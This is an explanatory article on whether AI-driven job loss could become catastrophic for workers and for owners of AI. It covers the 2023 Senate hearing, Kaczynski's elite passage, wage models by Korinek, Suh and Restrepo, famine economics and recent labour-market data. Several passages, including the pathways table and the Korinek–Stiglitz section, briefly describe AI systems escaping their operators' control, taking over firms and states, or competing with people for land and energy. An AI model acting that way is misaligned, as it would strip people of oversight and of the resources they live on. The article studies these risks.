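# Catastrophic risks from AI-driven job loss, for displaced workers and for owners of AI

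## The claim, its origins and the terms it needs

Some economists, political scientists and AI researchers argue that job loss from artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe if AI systems come to do most of the work people now do for pay. This claim goes beyond the usual concerns about who loses work, how soon they find more and what governments should do for them in the meantime. People who live by working could lose their income, along with the political influence they have because others need their labour. The owners of the AI systems could also lose if nobody can afford what the systems make, if somebody stronger takes their property, or if the systems themselves take control. No country has yet lost most of its paid work to machines, so the claim is conditional.

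The subject came up, by way of a misunderstanding, at a United States Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was a witness. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, read Altman's own words back to him: superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal then offered an interpretation. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he said, "which is really my biggest nightmare." (Some retellings put the exchange in July, perhaps because the same subcommittee held another AI hearing on July 25, whose record is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023).)

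Altman was writing about extinction, not jobs. The sentence comes from his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), which goes on to compare superhuman intelligence with an engineered virus, a threat he thought more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human being. Elsewhere in the post, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls, he wrote that if humans are no longer the fittest species "we may go away." Blumenthal mistook this warning about extinction for one about unemployment, which people who worried about extinction found both funny and dispiriting. His phrase "the effect on jobs" stuck. After a later Senate hearing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that almost nobody in the room would acknowledge any worry beyond "the effect on jobs", which he put in quotation marks, apparently with Blumenthal in mind.

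Altman did not correct the senator. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was good at "tasks, not jobs", that it would automate some jobs away entirely, and that the jobs that followed would be better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the committee that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* remarked that he seemed unwilling to answer as he had before, and The Japan Times (2023) wrote that the senators seemed to go along with his optimism about work. Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a public statement on "the risk of extinction from AI".

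Blumenthal misread Altman, but Marcus took the fear behind the remark seriously. He told the same hearing that new jobs had always appeared in the past but that this did not guarantee they would again, and that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what human minds can do) would replace a large fraction of human jobs. He said nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

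### Displacement, workers and owners

*Displacement* means machines taking over work that people did for pay, whether or not those people find other work. A typist who became a receptionist when word processors arrived counts as displaced, though she may never have been out of a job. Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs is useful because software that takes over half of a clerk's tasks can leave the clerk employed, perhaps on better work, or can let the firm keep one clerk where it had two. The number of automated tasks is not enough to predict which will happen.

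*Full automation* is a hypothetical state in which machines can do nearly all paid work at least as well as people and more cheaply. The cost condition matters because a robot that lays bricks perfectly but costs twice a bricklayer's wage displaces nobody. Much of the disagreement over catastrophic job loss is about how much automation a given argument requires. Some arguments require nearly full automation and lose their force if people keep even a modest range of work that machines cannot do or cannot do cheaply.

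The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. If a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages and salaries, its labour share is 60 percent. Suppose automation doubles income to 200 while the labour share drops to 40 percent. Workers now receive 80 in total, up from 60, and owners receive 120, up from 40. A falling labour share therefore does not prove that pay is falling. The more pessimistic arguments require pay to fall in absolute terms, in the worst case below the *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage on which a person can live.

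*Workers* are people whose income comes mainly from selling their labour, including surgeons and software engineers as well as warehouse staff. *Owners* are people whose income comes mainly from capital, especially from firms that build or use AI. Many people belong partly to both groups. A nurse with a workplace pension owns small stakes in several hundred companies, and an engineer at an AI firm may hold shares worth many times her salary. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58 percent of US families held shares, either directly or indirectly, such as through retirement accounts.

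The overlap is much smaller when measured in money, though. The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, estimates in its *World Inequality Report 2026* that the richest tenth of the world's adults own about 75 percent of all personal wealth and the poorer half about 2 percent. The top 1 percent own some 37 percent. People in the middle hold much of their wealth in their homes, which give them shelter but no share of a data centre's profits. State pensions do not always help either, because many governments pay them out of current taxes, a large part of which falls on wages. A retired teacher on such a pension still depends on other people's work for her income. For most of the world's population, then, savings would soften the loss of wages for a while but could not replace them.

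### Two distinctions about risk

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide depression that lasted fifteen years and killed millions through hunger and untreated illness would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover. Blumenthal's remark blurred this distinction. Altman had written about the continued existence of the species, and unemployment, even at dreadful levels, does not by itself cause extinction. An argument that job loss threatens human survival therefore needs further steps.

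The definition of existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which matters more for this subject than extinction does. A world in which a few families ruled forever and nobody could remove them might count as such a loss, even if everyone in it ate well. Reasonable people disagree about whether it should. The answer depends largely on whether the families' rule would be permanent, and confident predictions that a political order will last forever have a poor record.

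Job loss can also matter in two ways. It may be a *direct risk*, where the loss itself harms people because they cannot buy food or lose the means to defend their rights. Or it may be a *risk factor*, which makes other dangers more likely or harder to handle. For example, a government with collapsing tax receipts and crowds in the street would be less able to contain an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. Showing a direct risk requires tracing the harm to the people it reaches, while showing a risk factor requires only a plausible way for job loss to worsen an already serious danger. Jess Whittlestone, a British AI policy researcher, has argued that job loss can itself be an extreme risk.

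### Where the claim comes from

The two-sided version of the claim predates the current AI boom. In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. The essay quotes a passage that Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and that had troubled him ever since. The passage supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so no human effort is needed, and then considers different ways events could unfold.

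In one branch people let the machines make their own decisions. Nobody hands over power on purpose and no machine seizes it. As society grows more complicated, people accept the machines' decisions because those decisions work better, until the choices that keep everything running are too complex for any human to make. By then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". (AI researchers now discuss a closely related process under the name *gradual disempowerment*.)

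In the other branch, only a few humans keep control. An ordinary person might control their own car or computer, but a "tiny elite" controls the large systems. The author says this is much like today, with two differences. Better techniques give the elite more control over everyone else, and the masses become "a useless burden on the system" because their work is no longer needed. What happens to them depends on the character of the elite. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. A soft-hearted one would keep everybody fed, healthy and busy with a wholesome hobby, and would send anyone still dissatisfied for "treatment". People in this society might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

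Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage, though Kurzweil's book doesn't name him until the next page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over seventeen years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Kaczynski's step from "superfluous" to "exterminated" depends entirely on the elite's temperament, about which he offers no evidence. He also assumes that the elite stays united, keeps control of its machines and has no trouble with rivals or markets. In his account, owners are harmed only in the first branch, along with everyone else. But the passage usefully separates whether humans stay in charge from whether most humans do well, two questions that people often confuse. The soft-hearted variant shows that people can be materially comfortable without doing well.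 The usual word for what happens to the masses there is *disempowerment*, the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is *relative* if people stay comfortable and *absolute* if they can no longer meet their basic needs.

Joy paired it with a passage from the roboticist Hans Moravec that does contain an economic mechanism. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. He added that there was probably some breathing room, because markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and a tax on the output of robots, the best-known remedy, could keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

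Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, and his answer does little to address Kaczynski's argument, because in the first of Kaczynski's branches people lose control through gradual change. Joy mainly feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines, which can all copy themselves, would put mass destruction within reach of small groups who had nothing but knowledge. Job loss was a smaller part of his alarm than readers might assume from how often the elite passage is quoted.

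Sixteen years later, the political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk made a political argument for the second branch in *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016). They begin with Thomas Hobbes, who held that people are so nearly equal in strength and intelligence that no one can claim a benefit that others may not claim too. Drutman and Mounk ask whether people would still believe this if machines were stronger and quicker than anyone, and whether the owners of those machines would go on honouring the claims of people they no longer need "to staff their companies, or to fight their wars".

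Such people would have lost *leverage*, the power to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as labour, taxes or military service. A real-world comparison is the *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. In outline, Drutman and Mounk start from estimates at the time that half of existing jobs were in danger. If anything close to that happened, they argue, most people's wages would fall or disappear and the middle class would shrink, leaving a small upper class served by technology and a large lower class with little to sell. The upper class would then have too much to lose from democratic redistribution, and would either capture the democratic process or drop the pretence of democracy.

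Redistribution could prevent this, they say, but the more unequal a society becomes, the harder the people at the top will fight it. In their view, a remedy that is difficult early on may therefore be impossible later. They consider a science-fiction robot revolt less likely than an equally frightening outcome, in which robots subjugate most people "at the behest of a narrow elite of human masters."

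Parts of the essay are dated. Its examples are kitchen robots, shelf-stacking and self-driving trucks, and the estimate of half of all jobs measured what machines might be able to do rather than what employers will pay them to do. The political argument depends on a very large number of jobs disappearing, whichever go first, and on owners acting together to defend their wealth.

In the same period, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called the people at the bottom the "useless class". In his book *Homo Deus* he describes them as unemployable, which is worse than unemployed because no retraining would give them skills they could sell. The newsletter post *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society* credits Harari with popularizing the phrase and compares it with a newer one from social media, the "permanent underclass". That phrase usually comes with advice to build up capital or get a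 job at an AI laboratory before it is too late. The advice assumes that owners will be safe. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* attacks that assumption, arguing that if a permanent underclass forms, property, shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and guns will not keep anybody out of it, including billionaires.

### The pathways

That essay and Drutman and Mounk's share a premise about automation but reach opposite conclusions about owners, largely because they differ on who ends up in charge. In Drutman and Mounk's scenario, a small group of people does. In the first of Kaczynski's branches, there has been a *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems rather than any group of people determine what happens, and shares keep their value only as far as those systems respect ownership. The table sorts the main pathways by who is harmed and who holds power afterwards. "Workers only" means that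 owners could escape harm, and workers with small savings count as workers.

| Pathway | Who is harmed | Who holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall below subsistence | Workers only | Some people: the owners |
| States and firms stop needing workers, who lose their leverage | Workers only | Some people: owners, or whoever runs the state |
| Job loss sets off mass unrest and political violence | Workers, and owners too | Some people: whichever side wins |
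| Customers no longer have money to spend | Workers, and owners too | Some people |
| A government or a stronger rival takes the owners' property | Owners too | Some people, probably fewer than before |
| AI systems come to run firms and states | Workers, and owners too | AI systems |

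## How automation could take away a living wage

Wages could fall below subsistence if employers found that machines do the same work for less than a person needs to live on, even if no one seized power or wished workers harm. Two centuries of mechanisation have not had that result, so anyone who predicts it for AI has to explain what would be different.

### Why earlier machines left people with work

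Matthew Barnett notes in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that average wages and living standards have risen, and high unemployment has never become permanent, despite long-standing fears that automation would cause mass unemployment. Most economists have concluded that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys.

Automation can create work as well as remove it, partly because lower prices leave people with money to spend on other things. Suppose a town spends $100 a week on cloth, and power looms cut the price of the same cloth to $40. Some weavers lose their work, but the townspeople have $60 a week left over, and somebody has to supply whatever they buy with it, whether that is more cloth or restaurant meals. People who overlook this commit what economists call the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the belief that the number of jobs is fixed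 and every automated one is permanently lost.

Machines have also made the remaining human work more valuable. A crane needs someone to guide the load, and that person moves far more steel in an hour than a gang with ropes did. Firms can build cranes much faster than the adult population can grow, so a good part of the gain has gone to wages. New kinds of work also keep appearing. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new human tasks seem to have multiplied faster than machines have taken over old ones.

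The adjustment can still be slow and brutal. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) suggests reading the Great Depression this way, though most accounts give banks and monetary policy a larger part. In this account, farming improved so fast that it needed fewer people, farm incomes fell, and farm families stopped buying what the cities made. Farm workers couldn't borrow the money to move to the cities and retrain. On this reading, the slump ended when wartime government spending moved people into cities and trained them for factory work, so even in this case displaced workers had other jobs to move to.

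Korinek and Stiglitz note that every past wave of automation left large areas of work that only humans could do. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, so AGI would leave no such work. Cheap cloth would still give the townspeople $60 to spend on restaurant meals, but machines would cook them.

New occupations might not help much either, because a machine that can do all the tasks in a new job can do that job as soon as it appears. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the example of "prompt engineering", a job that appeared with chatbots but consists of things people had long done: deciding what one wants, typing it in, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

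### What the models predict for wages

Korinek and Stiglitz begin with a machine that is a perfect substitute for a worker. Output depends on capital (buildings, tools, vehicles) and on labour, which is the number of people plus the number of machine workers. In an invented example, output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 people, output is 100, and in a competitive market the workers and the owners of capital get 50 each. Adding 300 machine workers doubles output to 200, but labour is now more plentiful, so each worker's pay halves. The 100 people together earn 25. The owners of the machine workers get 75, and the owners of ordinary capital get 100, twice what they had.

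High returns then attract investment. Once capital has also quadrupled, output is 400 and pay per worker returns to its original level, so the people earn 50 again. Their share of output has dropped from a half to an eighth and will keep shrinking as owners add machines, but they are no poorer than before. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would not be too bad for workers, as long as workers care about their absolute income, not their relative income.

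The supply of land can't grow along with the number of machines. If production depends on land or another resource in fixed supply, growth eventually stalls, real wages fall, and the owners of that resource collect the gains. Workers also lose as tenants, because they need somewhere to live and richer people are bidding for the same land. In principle, a government could tax land rents and compensate the workers without reducing the supply of land.

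Korinek and Suh look at the route to full automation as well as its end. They break work down into small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine would need for each. A rising threshold separates the tasks that machines can do from those that still need people. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another, much as spare wheels don't make up for a missing engine. Write *K* for capital, *L* for labour and *Φ* for the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour then stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as

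*K* / *L* > *Φ* / (1 − *Φ*).

Wages stay above what an equivalent amount of capital earns only while each automated task has more capital working on it than each remaining human task has labour. Beyond that point, there are more people than the human-only tasks can usefully employ, so some go back to competing with machines and the wage drops to what the equivalent capital earns. If the economy has as much capital as labour, measured by the work each can do, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital, it happens at ten-elevenths, or about 91 percent.

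Workers might get little warning of a collapse in wages, because their pay could be rising fastest shortly before it. In Korinek and Suh's ten-to-one illustration, wages grow faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Wages start to plunge when that share reaches about 83 percent, and they have lost some 85 percent of their value by the time it reaches 91 percent.

That illustration holds capital fixed. In practice owners would invest more as automation raised their returns, and Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Their formulas, with the parameter values from their simulations, show how wages would respond if some tasks could always be done only by people. If the share of those tasks shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation speeds up wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages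 still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, capital accumulates too slowly to keep up and wages collapse, even though human-only tasks never run out. Their "business-as-usual" simulation assumes a rate of 1 percent, which gives growth of about 2 percent a year, with wages roughly keeping pace.

If machines can eventually do every task, no amount of saving can keep wages from collapsing. In Korinek and Suh's simulation with full automation 20 years away, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. With full automation five years away, they collapse after about three. Output growth meanwhile accelerates, reaching 18 percent a year in the 20-year case. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse in that case too, but they begin to recover around the ninth year,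 once capital has caught up, which is a long wait for a household without savings.

The starting values in these simulations imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5, after full automation. Workers in the model would also earn 0.5 if machines could do nothing at all, so full automation takes away everything that machines added to pay, but no more. The wage falls further if production also depends on a fixed factor such as minerals or land. Labour then loses its scarcity even if some tasks always need people, and with the same discount and depreciation rates the wage would settle at 0.14.

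Two features of the model make this outcome less severe. Korinek and Suh assume a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so its total income soars even as its wages collapse. Only people who have nothing but their labour to sell would face catastrophe, and the model contains no such people. Korinek and Suh also allow that a society may choose to keep humans in some jobs, such as priest and judge. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do every job.

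In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that total wages end up higher than before AGI. (He discloses that he sits on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without it, and all other work *supplementary*. Producing food and energy would be bottleneck work, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics would be supplementary. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, because the computing power needed to do it is more useful elsewhere.

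A worker's pay then depends on the computing it would take to replace her. If a machine needs 1,000 units of computing to do a carpenter's day of work, and each unit could produce 20 cents' worth of output elsewhere, the carpenter's work is worth $200 a day because it frees that computing for other uses. Better software doesn't necessarily lower this wage. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for every kind of work, replacing the carpenter takes only 500 units, but each unit can now produce 40 cents' worth of output elsewhere, so her work is still worth $200 a day.

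The carpenter's pay stops growing. The economy expands with its computing power while she still gets $200, so labour's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at most about 10^28, and he cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 for machines.

He uses a thought experiment to argue that workers as a group still gain. Suppose a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced things the old way and earned what they did before AGI. If the wider economy is competitive and efficient, their move can't raise total output, so they must have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone as inside it.

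The argument is about total wages, so individual workers could still do badly. If computing is plentiful and better algorithms set the pace of automation, Restrepo expects a worker's pay to drop suddenly when machines learn the last task in their trade. The zone would also need land. He acknowledges that if anything besides computing and labour is scarce, "the logic breaks down", because the zone has to compete for it with the AGI economy. He thinks the harm would be limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and the returns to land combined would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But wealth is spread unevenly, and people who own little besides their labour could still lose.

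Restrepo's results differ from Korinek and Suh's partly because the baselines differ. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh's floor is likewise the wage of a worker without machines, but they measure the fall to it from the much higher wage that machines had made possible. Both results can be true, though someone paying a mortgage out of today's salary will care more about the fall.

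Korinek and Restrepo's substantive disagreement is about land, energy and minerals. In both of Korinek's papers, the fixed supply of these resources lowers wages, while Restrepo expects AGI to make them less of a constraint. This disagreement matters more to a living wage than whether any jobs survive. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough, though he offers that as an "intriguing possibility". Even if he is right, pay in those jobs would be limited, since employers would automate any work whose wage rose above the cost of the computing.

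### Comparative advantage and a four-dollar wage

A common reply to this is that people will always have something to trade, because of *comparative advantage*, a principle economists usually credit to David Ricardo. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in a day, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. Both sides gain if the person cooks, the machine writes, and they trade each meal for between half a report and five reports.

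The argument from comparative advantage is sound however large the machine's lead becomes, but it guarantees only that a person does at least as well by trading as by working alone. She could still be worse off than before the machine arrived, or earn too little to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people with horses. We still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No law of economics ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above any given level.

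The example also assumes that the number of machines is fixed, which makes the machine's time valuable. If anyone can build another machine to do the cooking, the cost of that machine limits what the person can be paid. Computing power may well stay scarce, as Restrepo assumes, but in his model the wage still can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

In a hypothetical example, a machine does a day's work for $4, and a person needs $10 a day to live. No employer will pay her more than $4 for a day's work, because the machine is available at that price. If she also owns land that brings in $8 a day, she has $12, which is enough to live on. Without the land, she would have to do two and a half days' work every day to earn the $10 she needs, which is impossible.

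In practice she probably wouldn't get even the $4. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that an employer has no use for a worker whose wage is too low to keep her fed and fit to work. In models of very poor countries, the same problem leads to unemployment, and no one is hired at the starvation wage.

Machines would also make food cheaper, but a worker's wage could fall by more than her expenses. Suppose her daily necessities cost $10, of which $2 is for half a day of machine work and $8 is for land and energy. If the machine's cost halves, her necessities fall to $9, but her wage, which matches the machine's daily cost, falls from $4 to $2. Cheaper land and energy would help her more. If the machine's cost stayed the same but better farming and solar power cut the land and energy part from $8 to $1.50, she could live on $3.50 a day and her $4 wage would be enough.

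AI could instead raise those prices, because data centres and the factories that build robots need land and electricity. If their demand doubled the price of land and energy, necessities would cost $18. The woman with the plot would collect $16 in rent and earn $4 in wages, so she could get by. Her landless neighbour would have only the $4 he or she could earn. In Hans Moravec's scenario, robot industries price people out in the same way.

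Korinek and Stiglitz describe how people and AI systems might compete for resources if people could no longer assert ownership over the systems. At first it would look like a boom, because AI would mostly use things that people hardly want for themselves, such as silicon. As the systems multiplied, they would drive up the price of land and energy. The population might then shrink without anyone starving, because people who couldn't afford children would have fewer. Korinek and Stiglitz call this part of their paper speculative and give one of the best reasons to doubt it: humanity uses only about 0.1 percent of the energy that the earth receives from the sun, so energy use could grow a great deal before anyone had to go without. But prices would rise in the same way if people still owned the AI systems and bid for land and energy on behalf of their data centres.

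### How lost income kills

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve while there is food for sale nearby. He used *entitlement* to mean what a person can obtain by growing food, selling labour or goods, or claiming what the state owes them. A farm labourer works for wages and buys rice with them. If the work disappears, or the price of rice rises sharply while wages stay the same, the labourer starves even if food is plentiful.

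Sen's main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. He calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and the wages of rural labourers had not kept pace. Fishermen and craftsmen suffered too, because their hungry neighbours stopped buying from them. Many workers in Calcutta got subsidised rice through their employers or the government, and most of them survived. Later historians have argued that the harvest was worse than Sen believed. The dispute continues, but it affects his account of what set off the famine more than his account of who died in it.

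The worker on $4 a day is in the same position as the labourer. A fully automated economy could produce more food than any in history, and sellers could still have no reason to sell it to her. Sen applied the point to rich countries too. He wrote that social security kept the unemployed in Britain and the United States from starving by guaranteeing them a minimum, and that high average incomes would not have protected them without it.

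Public relief works quickly where governments provide it. When drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the state hired close to five million people at the peak to build roads and dig wells. Their cash wages drew in food from elsewhere, and there was no mass starvation. The wages were what let people buy food, so a government that doesn't need more roads could hand out the money without requiring work.

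Fully automated economies would have plenty of output to tax, but the output might not be in the countries where people had lost their wages. If machines took over the work of garment workers in Dhaka and call-centre staff in Manila, most of the profits could arise somewhere their governments can't tax. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, which today means some 800 million people. A collapse in wages across the poorer countries, without relief, could reach that number. (Whether unemployment could go further and threaten the species is a separate dispute.)

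Job loss also harms people in countries with a safety net. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter linked Pennsylvania workers' earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records, and compared long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. In the year after the layoff, the displaced men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that continued, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose between a year and a year and a half of life. The men whose earnings fell furthest had the largest increases in mortality. Poor health is less likely to explain why these men lost their jobs, because employers lay off healthy and sick workers together in a mass layoff.

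Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie followed workers in Sweden, a country with generous support for the unemployed, after their workplaces closed. Men's risk of death was 44 percent higher over the first four years. Women's overall risk did not rise measurably, but suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among both men and women.

These are large relative increases in small risks. If a middle-aged man has, say, a four in a thousand chance of dying in a given year, doubling it makes eight in a thousand. Famine can kill a far larger share of people. The Pennsylvania figures also can't simply be scaled up to a whole population, because those men lost good jobs while others around them kept theirs. The economist Christopher Ruhm found that when unemployment rises in an American state, total deaths fall slightly (fewer people die on the roads, for example), although suicides rise. No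 one has measured what happens when most people lose their work for good, and the effect would depend heavily on the relief they got.

### What the labour market shows so far

Automation had not caused mass job loss in the United States by late 2026. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, and there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts these figures with a May 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market and didn't expect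 AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

McCrory's strongest evidence is that unemployment had not worsened for people in jobs with many tasks that users hand over to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to people in less exposed jobs. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. The Labor Department's catalogue of occupations contains no job in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs a person to direct the system and catch its errors. Even so, the headline on Lichtenberg's article is premature, since Amodei's five years run until 2030.

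In May 2026, Amodei himself described a mechanism that would keep people employed. If machines do 90 percent of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10 percent, which expands to fill the working day and makes each person about ten times as productive. As with the crane operator, this works only while there is a part of the job that machines don't do. A month later, he warned that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

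Young workers look worse off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) to show that employment was falling among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in those occupations 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. This is compatible with McCrory's result, because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer and may be working in a shop. But firms also hire fewer beginners for other reasons, such as high interest rates or overhiring a few years earlier, so it is hard to be sure how much of the gap is due to AI.

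Neither finding is much evidence about full automation. Smith would expect low unemployment and healthy wages if people will always find new tasks. Korinek and Suh's model also predicts them for an economy that has not yet reached its threshold, since wages in the model keep rising until shortly before they collapse. The present figures are, however, evidence against the claim that AI is already a general substitute for human labour.

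Some people inside the industry expect that to change soon. In November 2026, Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*, reported on an interview with the Anthropic safety researcher Tao Lin. Lin predicted that everyone would lose their current job, move briefly to another occupation, and then become permanently unemployable and dependent on the state. He thought this very likely, and put the chance of AI taking over at less than 50 percent. Wilkins pointed out that Lin spoke days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, that the company pays its staff partly in shares, and that frightening claims about a product can make it look valuable. These are reasons to discount Lin's confidence, though McCrory's reassurances come from the same company. Lin's forecast can be checked early, because people would have to change occupations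 in enormous numbers before they became unemployable. The figures for 2026 show no movement on that scale.

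## What workers lose when states and firms no longer need them

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that governments would keep supporting people who had lost their wages. In The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, they argue that states and companies treat ordinary people well largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need. If it did, officials and executives could come to treat people worse simply by responding to incentives as they do now.

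### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine give two reasons why large organisations look after people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or credibly threatening to revolt. The "intelligence curse" that Drago and Laine describe is mainly about the first reason.

A government funded by taxes gains when its citizens become more productive. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and adds $60,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a 30 percent tax rate, the state gets back $18,000. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.) If machines take over the work that schools prepare people for, schooling no longer raises earnings and the state gets nothing back. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to roads, courts, help for small businesses and the safety nets that let people take risks. Companies have similar reasons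 to treat employees well. Silicon Valley firms do their engineers' laundry because engineers are scarce, and they could stop if software did the engineering.

The state would still collect revenue, but from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and suggest that the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' budgets start to look like those. Governments would then spend on whatever increased their revenue from AI, such as power stations and data centres. A country that instead paid its citizens a basic income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on better AI.

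Drago and Laine argue that even jobs people want a human to do, which are often said to be safe, depend on somebody paying for them. Most parents would rather leave their children with a human teacher than with a machine, but in Drago and Laine's view, a state with no use for educated workers has little reason to fund schools.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about a possibility he considers extreme but worth taking seriously. He points out that even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and protected them in return. He also sees a problem with taxation. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that cook, clean and farm its own land, there are no sales or wages left to tax. Few families could be that self-sufficient,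 though, because they would still have to buy chips, metals and electricity. A government could tax those purchases, or the land and the robots themselves.

Economists who are more hopeful about public finances often focus on how much money governments will have. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will enlarge the tax base, so that governments can collect more and provide better public goods without raising tax rates. Drago and Laine could accept all of that, but they doubt that governments would want to spend the money on people, however much they had.

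### What happened in oil states

The name "intelligence curse" alludes to the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. Rentier states are the nearest existing comparison to a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes, and they have turned out very differently. The Intelligence Curse quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down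 from 263.

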